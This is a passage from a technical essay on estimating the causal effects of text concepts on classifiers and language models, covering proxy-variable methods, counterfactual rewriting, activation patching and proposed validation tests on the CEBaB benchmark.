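Information that a layer has lost can't affect the output if all later computation starts from that layer, so a proxy built from the layer may not need that information. If the output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, that sum reproduces the output exactly. But the sum also responds to service praise, so it can't serve as W unless the analyst removes that response without also removing part of the response to the unlabeled concepts.

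### How a richer confounder can destroy overlap

Including more concepts in U makes A easier to predict from U, which leads to the same tradeoff that Lin and colleagues found for detailed text representations. Suppose each unlabeled concept appears in half of all reviews, independently of the others. Its presence doubles the odds that a review praises the service, and its absence halves them. With ten such concepts, 11% of reviews would have odds of at least 64 to 1 for or against praise. With forty, 43% would. Among these reviews, each one with the rarer service label would need a weight of at least 65 to represent all the reviews with the same combination of concepts.

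Noisy proxies can hide this problem. In the original example, the probability of service praise is 80% with food praise and 20% without it. Grouping the reviews by the tick box instead gives 69% and 27%, so the overlap looks better than it is. With many concepts and only a few proxies, the gap between apparent and actual overlap could be much larger.

An analyst who lets U stand for everything in a layer's activations will probably lose overlap entirely, because the activations also encode service praise.

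### Why many labeled concepts do not reveal a shared hidden cause

Some benchmarks label dozens of concepts, but an analyst cannot, in general, estimate a missing concept from those labels and then adjust for it. Suppose a good evening makes diners more positive about the service, the portions and the parking. The analyst could fit a factor model, which explains associations among variables by a shared hidden cause, and adjust for the estimated cause. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows that this approach can fail even if the labels are independent of one another among diners who had equally good evenings.

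D'Amour's first counterexample is a linear model with normally distributed variables. Associations among the labels show how strongly the hidden cause is related to each label, but not how much it contributes to the output. Models that attribute different shares of the output to the hidden cause and the labeled concepts can therefore fit the data equally well. In one numerical case, the effects that fit the data ranged from values with the opposite sign to nearly twice the true size. The range stays just as wide relative to the true effects in a version where the number of labels grows without limit.

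In the second counterexample, the labels determine exactly how common the hidden cause is and how it relates to each label, but not how it relates to the output among reviews with the same labels. Suppose that, among reviews with a given set of labels, 60% follow a good evening and 50% get a favorable rating. The share with both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. If half of all reviews follow a good evening, the probability of a favorable rating when someone sets the labels to these values could be from 42% to 58%.

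With enough labels, the analyst may be able to tell almost perfectly which diners had a good evening. But then some combinations of labels occur only after good evenings and others only after bad ones, so overlap fails. D'Amour combines these arguments to prove that, without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, the labels identify the effects only when there is no confounding to correct.

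Estimation software will usually produce an estimate even when the data don't determine the effect. D'Amour fitted the binary model to 15,000 simulated data points and added a weak penalty that favored certain solutions. Changing the penalty could move the estimate to any point in the range of possible effects. With two valid proxies, the penalty made almost no difference, although the estimates still varied considerably from sample to sample.

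The theorem concerns the effect of setting all the labels at once. For the effect of a single concept, D'Amour suggests using some of the other labeled variables as proxies. Remarks about portions could serve as W, and remarks about parking could serve as Z if the classifier ignores parking. These labels would have to meet the same independence and completeness requirements as any other proxies.

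### Identification without completeness

Kallus and colleagues' alternative to completeness requires that a true outcome bridge exist and that the observable equation for the treatment bridge have a solution. Both conditions can hold even when the proxies have too few values for completeness. Suppose the tick box in the ambiance example is for recommending "the food and the setting", and diners tick it with probability 0.1 + 0.6U + 0.18V. The box has two values and the pair of concepts has four levels, so W is not complete. But food and ambiance praise each affect the box 1.2 times as much as they affect the score, so dividing W by 1.2 and adding a constant for each value of A gives a true bridge. The photo still depends only on food praise, and the two-proxy formula gives exactly 0.10.

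For this to work, W has to respond to the unlabeled concepts in the same proportions as the network does. If ambiance praise raised the probability of a tick by 0.30 instead of 0.18, the estimate would be 0.066. If ambiance praise had no effect on that probability, the estimate would be 0.147 again. The proxies would pass the invertibility check whether the effect was 0.18, 0.30 or zero.

A box that reflects people's preferences may well have the wrong proportions. On CEBaB, service affected the BERT classifier's predictions more than it affected human ratings, so the relative effects of food and ambiance could also differ between the two.

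### Many hidden causes that act through one concept

Some hidden causes don't add to the number of levels that the proxies must distinguish. Vlassis and colleagues show that Miao and colleagues' formula still works with any number of additional hidden causes, as long as these causes are unrelated to the output once the treatment and the main confounder are fixed. For example, the chef's skill, the weather and the diner's mood might influence what a diner writes about the service and the food. If they affect the score only through those remarks, the proxies need to distinguish only the levels of food praise.

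In two simulations with additional hidden causes and only binary variables, an ordinary regression missed the true effect by 10% and 11%, while the average error of the two-proxy formula was 0.2% or less.

This result helps with text classifiers because the diner's evening can affect the score only through the text. The analyst can therefore count the concepts in the text instead of all the circumstances behind them. But praise for the ambiance is in the text and affects the score directly, so the result doesn't apply to it.

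### Bounds instead of a single estimate

*Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculates a range for the effect instead of a single value. The method needs only one proxy and does not assume completeness, but it assumes that a bridge exists and is never negative.

In the original example, the calculation with W bounds the average score that reviews without service praise would have if they included it. This equals the average of h(W, 1) among those reviews. The bridge h is unknown, but h(W, 1) averages 0.70 among the reviews that do praise the service. The share of reviews with W = 1 is 0.34 without service praise and 0.76 with it, a ratio of 0.447. For W = 0, the shares are 0.66 and 0.24, a ratio of 2.75. Since h is never negative, the unknown average must lie between 0.447 × 0.70 = 0.31 and 2.75 × 0.70 = 1.93. Scores cannot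 exceed 1, so the upper limit is 1.

Combining the two groups puts E[Y | do(A = 1)] between 0.507 and 0.850. The same steps put E[Y | do(A = 0)] between 0.205 and 0.485, so the effect lies between 0.02 and 0.65. This range is wide, but it excludes zero even though it was computed from a single proxy and no food labels. In the example with ambiance, the range is −0.01 to 0.65. It contains the true effect even though no true bridge exists, but this is not guaranteed in other cases.

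The bounds based on Z use the highest and lowest average scores across the values of Z. They tend to be narrower, but they can be badly wrong. In the original example, they run from 0.28 to 0.46 and exclude the true effect of 0.10, even though the example satisfies every assumption of the two-proxy method. The treatment bridge in this example takes negative values, which violates Ghassami and colleagues' assumption, and an analyst with only the photo could not detect the violation.

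Ghassami and colleagues also tested their bounds with proxies that had too few values. The confounder had seven values, and the proxies had between three and six. The bounds based on W contained the true value in 98.4% to 100% of the simulations. The bounds based on Z contained it in 62.2% of the simulations when the proxies had three values and 92% when they had six.

They then applied the Z bounds to the SUPPORT data on right heart catheterization, using only whether a patient's oxygen measurement was above a cutoff. The estimated bounds ran from a loss of 2.25 days of survival to a loss of 0.09 days. With sampling error included, the range extended from a loss of 2.74 days to a gain of 0.40 days, so it's unclear from these data whether the procedure was harmful.

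Another version of the bounds uses both proxies and allows A to affect W and allows Z to affect the output. It still requires W and Z to be independent given A and the confounder, so errors shared by two probes on the same layer would invalidate the bounds.

### One proxy with known error rates

Vollmer and colleagues show that a single proxy can identify the effect if the analyst knows how the confounder produces the proxy. Suppose diners are known to tick the box in 90% of the reviews that praise the food and 20% of the others. Among reviews that praise the service, the share with W = 1 is 0.76, so the share that praises the food is (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.8. Similar arithmetic with the scores recovers the average score for every combination of food and service praise, and the ordinary adjustment formula then gives an effect of 0.10.

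Unlike the two-proxy estimate, this result is sensitive to the error rates. If the analyst believed they were 95% and 10%, the estimate would be 0.23. A food probe's error rates may be known on its training dataset but could be quite different on new reviews. The proxy also has to be unrelated to the score among reviews with the same food praise, which excludes most signals taken from the text.

For continuous variables, Vollmer and colleagues allow the proxy to be any one-to-one function of the confounder plus independent noise, provided the proxy has at least as many dimensions as the confounder. The noise can follow many common distributions, including the normal, but the analyst must know which one. A single proxy must still carry information about every unlabeled confounder, so knowing the tick box's error rates would not help with ambiance praise.

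### Balancing the proxies instead of solving for a bridge

*Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) does not use the bridge equation or require the analyst to decide which proxy is Z and which is W. The analyst divides the proxies into blocks, holds one out, and trains a model to condense the other blocks and the measured covariates into a short summary. Among reviews with the same summary, the held-out proxies and the covariates should have the same distribution with and without service praise. If they do, the analyst adjusts for the summary as if it were the confounder.

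The held-out block may affect the output, but it must carry no further information about A once the unlabeled concepts, the covariates and the other proxies are fixed. If the analyst doesn't know which block meets this condition, Jung suggests trying many divisions and taking the most common estimate among those that achieve balance. This works if the correct estimate is more common than any single wrong one.

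With only the photo and the tick box, balance is impossible. If the analyst holds out the box, the summary can depend only on the photo, but among reviews with a photo, 84% of those that praise the service have W = 1, compared with 48% of the others. Jung proves that the bias from imperfect balance is at most proportional to the remaining imbalance, but the multiplier depends on the unlabeled concepts, so the analyst can't calculate it. The method is better suited to rich proxies, such as medical images, that together contain nearly all the information about the confounder.

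Jung's method also requires a form of completeness. Any change in the unlabeled concepts that would alter the average outcome must also alter the held-out block or the covariates. Ambiance praise violates this condition. If the retained proxies recorded food praise perfectly and the tick box were the held-out block, balance would be exact and the estimate would be 0.147. Other divisions of the food proxies could also achieve balance and give the same wrong estimate, so taking the most common estimate would not correct the error.

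The method can use many activations, and the held-out block may affect the output, but the activations must reflect the unlabeled concepts without also encoding service praise. A layer that helps compute the score from the whole review is likely to encode both.

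## When direct intervention can replace proxies

All of these methods estimate effects from texts that already exist. But an analyst with a copy of the review classifier has an option that doctors lack: adding praise for the service to a review, scoring it again and comparing the two scores. This leads to a serious objection to using proxies at all:

1. The analyst can run the network on any text.
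2. The analyst can change the labeled concept in a text and leave everything else that affects the score alone.
3. The edited texts are typical of the texts that the attribution is about.
4. Therefore the average change in the score is the causal concept effect, and the analyst doesn't need proxies.

In the running example, adding service praise to a review raises its score by 0.10 whether or not the review praises the food. The food remarks are the same with and without the added praise, so their effect cancels out and no food labels are needed. The effect of ambiance praise cancels out too, even if the analyst has never thought of it. The two-proxy formula, by contrast, needs suitable proxies for every such concept.

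Premise 1 is true for anyone who can still run the network. Premise 2 is harder to satisfy.

### Edits by people, and a model trained on them

A person who edits a review can leave the food remarks alone without knowing that they matter. But human edits are expensive, and few datasets have as many as CEBaB. The Causal Proxy Model is an attempt to predict how a network would respond to an edit that nobody has written. (The word "proxy" here means a stand-in for the network, not a measurement of an unlabeled concept.)

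Wu and colleagues train this second network to produce the same output as the original network when given an ordinary review. When given a review and an instruction such as "make the service positive", it should produce the original network's output for the edited review. In one version, the instruction is an extra token at the end of the text. The other version reserves a block of activations for each concept. During training, they replace the service block with the one from another review that has the desired service label, which forces the network to store information about service there.

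Wu and colleagues trained the model on 19,684 pairs of texts that included human edits. They also tried a cheaper source, 74,574 pairs in which the edited text was replaced by a different review with the desired label and the same labels for every other aspect. For BERT, the best earlier methods had an L2 error of 0.74. The version with the extra token reduced this to 0.63 with matched reviews and 0.45 with human edits.

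Like the matched skin images, these matched reviews agree only on labeled concepts. Without food labels, a review that doesn't praise the service would often be matched with one that praises both the service and the food. In the running example, the model would learn an average effect of 0.40, which is no better than the raw difference. A human edit avoids this problem unless the editor also changes the food remarks.

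### Rewriting a text twice

Language models can edit far more texts than crowdworkers can, but they often make unrequested changes, such as fixing typos, even when told not to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for these side effects with a second rewrite. It studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and guide its training.

For a review that doesn't praise the service, the first rewrite adds praise and the second removes it. For a review that already praises the service, the first rewrite removes the praise and the second restores it. In both cases, RATE subtracts the score of the rewrite without praise from the score of the rewrite with praise, and doesn't use the original's score. A language model wrote both texts in each comparison, so both should have the same polish.

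Suppose polished prose raises a review's score by 0.05. Comparing each original with a single rewrite would give an effect of 0.15 for reviews that began without service praise and 0.05 for reviews that began with it. RATE would give 0.10 for both.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions:

- The side effects have the same distribution whether the rewrite adds the concept or removes it.
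- The side effects contribute to the score separately, so their contribution doesn't depend on the concept under study or on the attributes that rewriting leaves alone.

The second assumption could fail if praise for the service raises the classifier's score less in sloppy reviews than in tidy ones. RATE would then measure the effect of this praise in tidy reviews, which may be larger than its effect in the original reviews.

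To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel. They then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel on a reward model's score, an effect that should be close to zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is therefore −2.0, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the number of typos increased, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

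In a second test, Reber and colleagues selected 9,374 movie reviews so that the longer ones were more often positive, then estimated how length affects a sentiment classifier. The raw difference grew with the correlation between length and sentiment, while RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

The correction also matters for reward models in actual use. Raw comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Developers designed one reward model to be less biased toward long answers, but its improvement appears smaller under RATE than in the raw comparison. The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice.

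These tests don't cover the side effect that matters most for the restaurant reviews. A language model that adds praise for the waiter may also add praise for the food. Suppose this happens in 10% of the reviews that didn't praise the food, and that removing service praise also removes food praise from 10% of the reviews that had it. A single rewrite then gives an effect of 0.14. If the second rewrite undoes everything the first one did, RATE also gives 0.14.

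Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether the second rewrites have the same distribution of scores as the originals. Here the distributions would match, so the check would miss the problem. An analyst could still find it by reading some of the pairs, since the extra food praise is visible in the text. Purely observational data doesn't include such pairs.

### Copying activations from one run to another

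An analyst can also edit the network's activations instead of the text. In activation patching, the analyst runs the network on a source text, saves some of the activations, and inserts them while the network processes another text. Like ablation, this measures how an edit changes the output, but the edit may not correspond to the concept the analyst has in mind.

Patching the activations at every position of a layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole text, if the two texts have the same length and line up word for word. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* for networks where each layer uses only the previous layer's output. If the source review also praises the food, the patch therefore transfers that praise too. Researchers often try to isolate a concept by patching only one direction, which they train to change the output in the desired way.

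Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a direction can pass this test without carrying the information the network uses. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, which is always x. Only the third activation carries information to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

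Suppose the network is processing x = 1, and the analyst patches in a direction from a run with x = 5. The direction consists of equal parts of the first two activations. Their sum is 4 higher in the x = 5 run, and the patch adds half of this difference to each, which changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred x. But the third activation hasn't changed, and the patch worked only because it switched on the second activation, which is otherwise always 0.

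Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere together and John then gives something to a person whose name is missing. The right answer is "Mary". The researchers trained two directions to transfer information about which name came first. One was in an MLP layer, which processes each word position separately, and the other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Values above 100% mean the average preference reversed.

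| What the patch copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, without the part that the relevant later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, patching the direction had a large effect even though copying the whole layer had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that could not influence the output. The residual-stream direction passed both checks and was similar to the direction that later parts of the network use to choose a name (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). Patching can therefore find a direction that the network uses, but a change in the output isn't enough to show that it has.

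Other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation of the MLP result. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general explanation for directions that have a larger effect than the whole state. When a change in activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others change the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the source text changes two activations by (1, 0), and the output is their sum. Copying both activations changes the output by 1. Copying only the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and the perpendicular direction accounts for the other −0.207. Training that rewards larger effects favors directions like this one.

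In six language models, directions trained with such an objective had significantly larger effects than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. In the last state before the output, their median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, the results were typically within about 3% of that effect. The size of a learned direction's effect therefore depends partly on its training objective.

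### What feature scores reveal about edits

Researchers often choose sparse autoencoder features by scoring how strongly each feature's activity is associated with a behavior, then edit those features to change the behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these observational scores generally don't determine the effect of an edit.

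For example, suppose two activations are equal in every natural text, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first activation gives a slope of 1, but editing the first activation doesn't change the output. We can't tell from natural texts which activation matters, because the two never vary separately. Guo and colleagues show that when an edit moves the activations in a direction that natural texts don't cover, the observed data are compatible with any effect, positive or negative.

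An analyst with access to the network can determine a feature's effect on the output by calculating the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues found that, for features selected by one common method, the effect per unit of steering was typically only 3% to 5% of the regression slope. They also ablated single features in four models. When the ablation had an effect, the gradient predicted its sign 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The gradient became unreliable for very large edits, such as steering a feature to five times its maximum activation.

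These results support the objection to proxies when the question is about an activation edit. The analyst should make the edit or calculate the gradient, because data from natural texts may not determine the answer. But a feature that researchers call "service praise" may also respond to food praise, and the gradient would measure the feature's effect equally well whether or not it does.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, draws a similar distinction. A controlled edit shows what the manipulation does, but explaining how the unedited model computes its output takes more evidence. An ablation with no effect can also mislead, because another pathway may carry the same information. This could be why some features failed the ablation test in the null-control study.

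### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their main example is a language model that refuses some requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
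| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This edit changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new kinds of prompts |
| For one prompt that the model answered, a known change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | The same change would work for other prompts |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher rung. The two-proxy method starts with associations and relies on assumptions to reach a conclusion about an intervention. An edited text provides direct evidence about an intervention, but only about the edit someone made. It is evidence about service praise only if the edit changes service praise and nothing else that affects the score.

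Data from the right rung of the causal ladder may also not be enough to identify a concept. Joshi and colleagues consider a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them. A rewriting model that always changes praise for the food and praise for the service together would create the same problem.

### How strong an omitted concept would have to be

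Sometimes an analyst can neither edit the texts cleanly nor find credible proxies. Sensitivity analysis is a way to calculate how much an omitted concept could change the result. For isolated effects, Lin and colleagues adapt a bound from the general theory of omitted-variable bias:

(estimate − true effect)² ≤ σ² · ν² · C_Y² · C_D²

The analyst can estimate σ² and ν² from the data. The fidelity term, σ², is the average squared error when predicting the outcome from A and a representation of the rest of the text. The overlap term, ν², is the average squared weight, which is large when the rest of the text almost determines A. Lower is better for both, but a more detailed representation tends to lower σ² and raise ν². The analyst must choose C_Y and C_D, which describe how much the omitted information would add to the prediction of the outcome and to the weights.

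In the running example, suppose the analyst adjusts for nothing and every review scores exactly the average for its combination of food and service praise. Among reviews with the same service label, the variance of the scores is 0.04, so σ = 0.2. Half of all reviews praise the service, so every weight has size 1/0.5 = 2, and ν = 2. Food praise explains all the remaining variation in the scores, so C_Y = 1. Including food praise would raise the average squared weight from 4 to 6.25, an increase of 56.25%, so C_D = √0.5625 = 0.75. The bias is therefore at most 0.2 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.30, which equals the bias in the raw difference.

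Lin and colleagues summarize the result with a robustness value, the size of the estimate divided by σν. For the raw difference, this is 0.40/0.40 = 1. If C_Y times C_D is less than the robustness value, the true effect must have the same sign as the estimate. Here the product is 0.75, so the positive sign is correct. In the version of the example where service praise is rare among reviews that praise the food, the raw difference is −0.20 and the robustness value is 0.5. The product is still 0.75, so the bound can't guarantee that the estimate's negative sign is correct, and it is wrong.

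An analyst without food labels wouldn't know that the product is 0.75. Lin and colleagues suggest removing some recorded information, measuring how much predictive power is lost, and using the loss as a guide. This assumes that the missing concept is no more important than the information removed, but food praise could easily matter more than complaints about noise.

One test of the approach used Amazon reviews, with a simulated number of "helpful" votes that depended on ten categories of words. The effect of each category was estimated while adjusting for two to nine of the others. Adjusting for more categories moved the estimates closer to the true effects and improved fidelity, but it worsened overlap. The robustness value also rose, so in this dataset the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap.

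A second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, with results from a clinical trial as the benchmark. Most of the text representations gave estimates with the correct sign, but every 95% confidence interval included zero. One of the two representations with the highest robustness values gave the estimate closest to the trial's result. Its lower bound stayed positive even when Lin and colleagues calibrated C_Y and C_D by masking the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". But the bound accounts only for bias from omitted information, so the estimate could still be positive by chance.

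### Where proxies could still help

Some concepts are too diffuse to edit without changing others. A diner's knowledge of food may show in a review's vocabulary, choice of dishes and comparisons with other restaurants. A rewrite that makes the diner sound more knowledgeable would probably also change the tone and the amount of detail. If annotators can label the concept in existing reviews, two valid proxies could correct for an unlabeled concept that is correlated with it. But overlap still has to hold. If knowledgeable diners always write detailed reviews and other diners never do, neither rewriting nor proxies can separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of detail.

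Premise 1 is also false when a company has retired a model and kept only its inputs and outputs. If the logs include information the model never processed, such as photos attached to reviews, some of it could serve as a treatment-side proxy. The analyst could also train a copy of the model on the logs and run the copy on edited texts. Wu and colleagues' Causal Proxy Models predicted ratings about as accurately as the networks they imitated. But a copy may be unreliable for combinations of concepts that are rare in the logs, such as service praise without food praise, and clean edits would often produce those combinations.

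Proxies could also help with questions about texts as people naturally write them. GPT-4o might add a polished sentence about attentive staff where a diner would have written "nice waiter", and the classifier might respond more strongly to the polished version. The measured effect would then be correct for GPT-4o's praise but too large for the diners' own praise, which would make premise 3 false. Deleting praise that diners wrote themselves avoids this problem, but it gives the effect only for reviews that already praise the service. The two-proxy formula uses the diners' own wording and averages over the whole population, including reviews that don't mention the service.

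## How a proxy-based attribution could be tested and reported

An analyst who has clean human edits doesn't need proxies, but can use the edits to check whether proxies would have given the right answer. No published study appears to have run either of the two tests proposed below.

### Hiding a label that exists

An analyst could hide the food labels in CEBaB, the benchmark of edited restaurant reviews, estimate the effect of service using proxies, and compare the result with the effect of the human edits. Gao and Chen hid labels in the same way to test MCCE, but without proxies. Food is a good label to hide because it had the largest effect on the BERT classifier's ratings, so leaving it out could cause a large bias. The test would have five steps:

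1. Take the original reviews with a positive or negative service label and hide their food labels. The edited reviews are unsuitable here, because crowdworkers changed one aspect at a time, which weakens the natural link between food and service.
2. Split each review into two passages. Remove one, and let the classifier score only the other, which must contain the remark about the service.
3. Ask a language model what the removed passage implies about the food, and use the answer as Z. Ask a different model the same question about the scored passage, and use that answer as W.
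4. Estimate the effect of service with the two-proxy formula, adjusting for the ambiance and noise labels.
5. Find pairs of reviews that come from the same original and differ only in their service label. Remove the same passage from both, and average the difference in scores.

The separate passages and models follow Chen and colleagues' design for medical notes. Removing Z's passage prevents Z from affecting the score directly. CEBaB's food label has three values, so completeness requires the models to also have three possible answers.

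CEBaB contains 851 pairs in which one version praises the service and the other criticizes it. Step 5 can use only the pairs in which the editor did not change the removed passage, and many edits were extensive. Edit sizes peak at about 28% and 77% of a review's characters. Different editors also make different changes, so the analyst should compare average effects rather than effects on single reviews. In 176 cases, Abraham and colleagues had two edits of the same review with the same goal, and the human ratings of the two results usually differed by no more than one star.

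The number of reviews also limits the test. Abraham and colleagues trained their classifiers on one text from each of 1,755 groups of related reviews, which leaves 544 original reviews from other groups. The standard error would be about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the proxies were as informative as the photo and the tick box, but about 0.22 with photo rates of 60% and 50%, which would make the test almost uninformative. Training the classifier on restaurant reviews from another source would make all 2,299 originals available for the test.

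Many of the reviews are also too short to split. One reads, in full, "The food was average, but the service was terrible." It mentions the food once, so there is no second passage for the other proxy. The 2,299 originals cover only 1,084 restaurants, so for some reviews Z could come from another diner's review of the same restaurant, which the classifier doesn't process. This wouldn't require deleting anything, but Z would probably be weaker because diners can disagree about the food.

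The LIBERTy benchmark has longer texts, averaging 311 to 351 words in its three datasets. Toker and colleagues had GPT-4o write each text from a list of concept values, a fictional author and a template based on real-world text. An analyst could generate a second text from the same values with a different author and template, and take Z from it. Each dataset has only about 500 texts set aside for fitting an explanation method, so the analyst would need to generate more. Because GPT-4o would write both texts, patterns in its writing could also make the proxies correlated beyond what the shared concept values explain.

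### Which result would count against the method

The analyst should compute four estimates and compare each with the effect of the human edits. The middle column shows what the estimates would be in the running example, where the true effect is 0.10.

| Estimate | Running example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for food | 0.40 | Measures the bias from hiding the label |
| Adjustment for W alone | 0.28 | Shows what one proxy can do as an ordinary covariate |
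| Two-proxy formula | 0.10 | The method under test |
| Adjustment for the hidden label | 0.10 | Shows what an analyst with food labels would find |

If the unadjusted estimate already matches the effect of the edits, there is no bias to remove, so the test is uninformative. If adjusting for the real food labels doesn't produce a match, the mismatch has another cause. For example, CEBaB may lack a label for some other important concept, or the praise editors wrote may differ from the praise diners write.

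It would count against the method if the two-proxy estimate were no closer to the effect of the edits than the estimate that adjusts for W alone, or if it differed from the effect of the edits by more than sampling error could explain. A single failure might be due to a poor choice of passages. But there are 12 ways to hide one of CEBaB's four aspects and estimate the effect of another, and failures in most of them would be hard to explain that way. The analyst should choose the passages, models and questions in advance, because trying many combinations would probably produce a match by chance.

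The hidden labels can also help explain a failure. After recording the estimates, the analyst can restore the labels and check directly whether Z and W meet the independence assumptions, which an analyst who never had food labels could not do.

### A network with planted concepts

Human edits give only an approximate answer. To get an exact one, an analyst could generate reviews with known concepts and train a network to compute a known function of them, such as 0.2 + 0.1A + 0.5U. The network won't learn this function perfectly, so the analyst should measure the true effect by generating each review with and without service praise and running the network on both versions.

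Researchers already use networks with known mechanisms to test other interpretability methods. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests language models on 84 circuits with 163 labeled components. The circuits come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow known programs. Training penalizes components outside the intended circuit for any contribution to the output.

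The same kind of training might produce a review classifier in which the analyst knows which components affect the score. A reading from a component outside this circuit would have almost no direct effect on the score, so the analyst could study shared errors separately from direct effects.

With planted concepts, the analyst can also violate one assumption at a time and check whether the estimate is wrong by the predicted amount. If shared errors make up half of the covariance between the proxies, the formula should give 0.25. If the network also responds to ambiance praise, as in the earlier example, the formula should give 0.147.

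If every assumption held and the estimate were still wrong in a large sample, the mathematics or the code would have to contain a mistake. A correct estimate would be weaker evidence than a success on CEBaB, because the analyst would have designed the test so that the assumptions held.

### Checks when nobody knows the answer

In a real application, the analyst has no hidden labels to restore, but four checks can still expose some problems.

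The simplest check is whether Z and W are associated within each level of A, as informative proxies should be. Ringlein and colleagues also recommend checking that Z is associated with the output within levels of A, and that W is associated with A. If the independence assumptions hold, only the unlabeled concept can produce these associations. An association between Z and A, or between W and the output, is weaker evidence because the method allows a direct link between the variables in each pair.

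Finding all these associations doesn't prove that the proxies are valid, since invalid proxies can produce them too. Chen and colleagues suggest an upper limit on the odds ratio, but this detects only some cases of shared error. The associations may also be missing because there is little confounding to correct.

The second check is to repeat the analysis with other pairs of proxies. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* suggests doing this with different subsets of the candidates for W. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, at least one assumption is false, but estimates that agree could still share a bias.

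In the third check, the analyst uses the same proxies to estimate the effect of a variable that can't affect the output. Suppose the restaurant records which diners left a generous tip. This record isn't an input to the classifier, so if tipping doesn't change what diners write, the estimated effect of a generous tip should be zero after adjusting for service praise.

This check can sometimes detect a concept that the proxies miss. In the example with unlabeled ambiance praise, suppose generous tips depend on food and ambiance praise in the same way that service praise does. The two-proxy formula would then give about 0.045 for the tip instead of zero. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error would be about 0.035, so the analyst would need roughly 5,000 reviews to detect the problem reliably. If tips were unrelated to ambiance praise, the check would not detect the missed concept.

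The last check is to find how large a violation would have to be to change the conclusion. Cobzaru and colleagues call their bias formulas a first step toward this kind of analysis. In the running example, the estimate of 0.10 is fragile. The formula subtracts 0.30 from the raw difference, but if only a fraction s of the proxies' covariance comes from food praise and the rest comes from shared errors, the right amount to subtract is 0.30/s. The true effect would therefore be zero if a quarter of the covariance came from shared errors.

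| Check | What a bad result can refute | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association between Z and W within levels of A | That both proxies are informative about U | Whether shared errors cause the association |
| Agreement across pairs of proxies | That every pair is valid | Whether all the pairs share a bias |
| A concept known to have no effect | That the method's assumptions hold for that concept | Whether the proxies miss a concept unrelated to it |
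| Sensitivity to leakage | Nothing by itself | Whether a leak of the critical size exists |

These checks can't establish that the analyst has thought of every unlabeled concept that matters, that a true bridge exists, or that A takes each of its values at every level of U.

### An audit of interpretability papers

Readers can judge these assumptions only if researchers state them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for such statements in ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight relied at least partly on a validation metric, such as how well a circuit reproduces a network's behavior, without clearly separating it from the assumptions behind their causal claims.

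In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated sections. But they worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show whether a section exists in the main text. Only the first audit provides direct evidence on that question, and in it a single person coded ten papers that Lin and Liu chose deliberately.

The two coders in the second audit also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (Cohen's kappa 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Lin and Liu argue this strengthens the case for clearer disclosure, but it could also mean the coding rules were unclear.

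Their recommendation doesn't depend on the exact counts. They ask researchers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.
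5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

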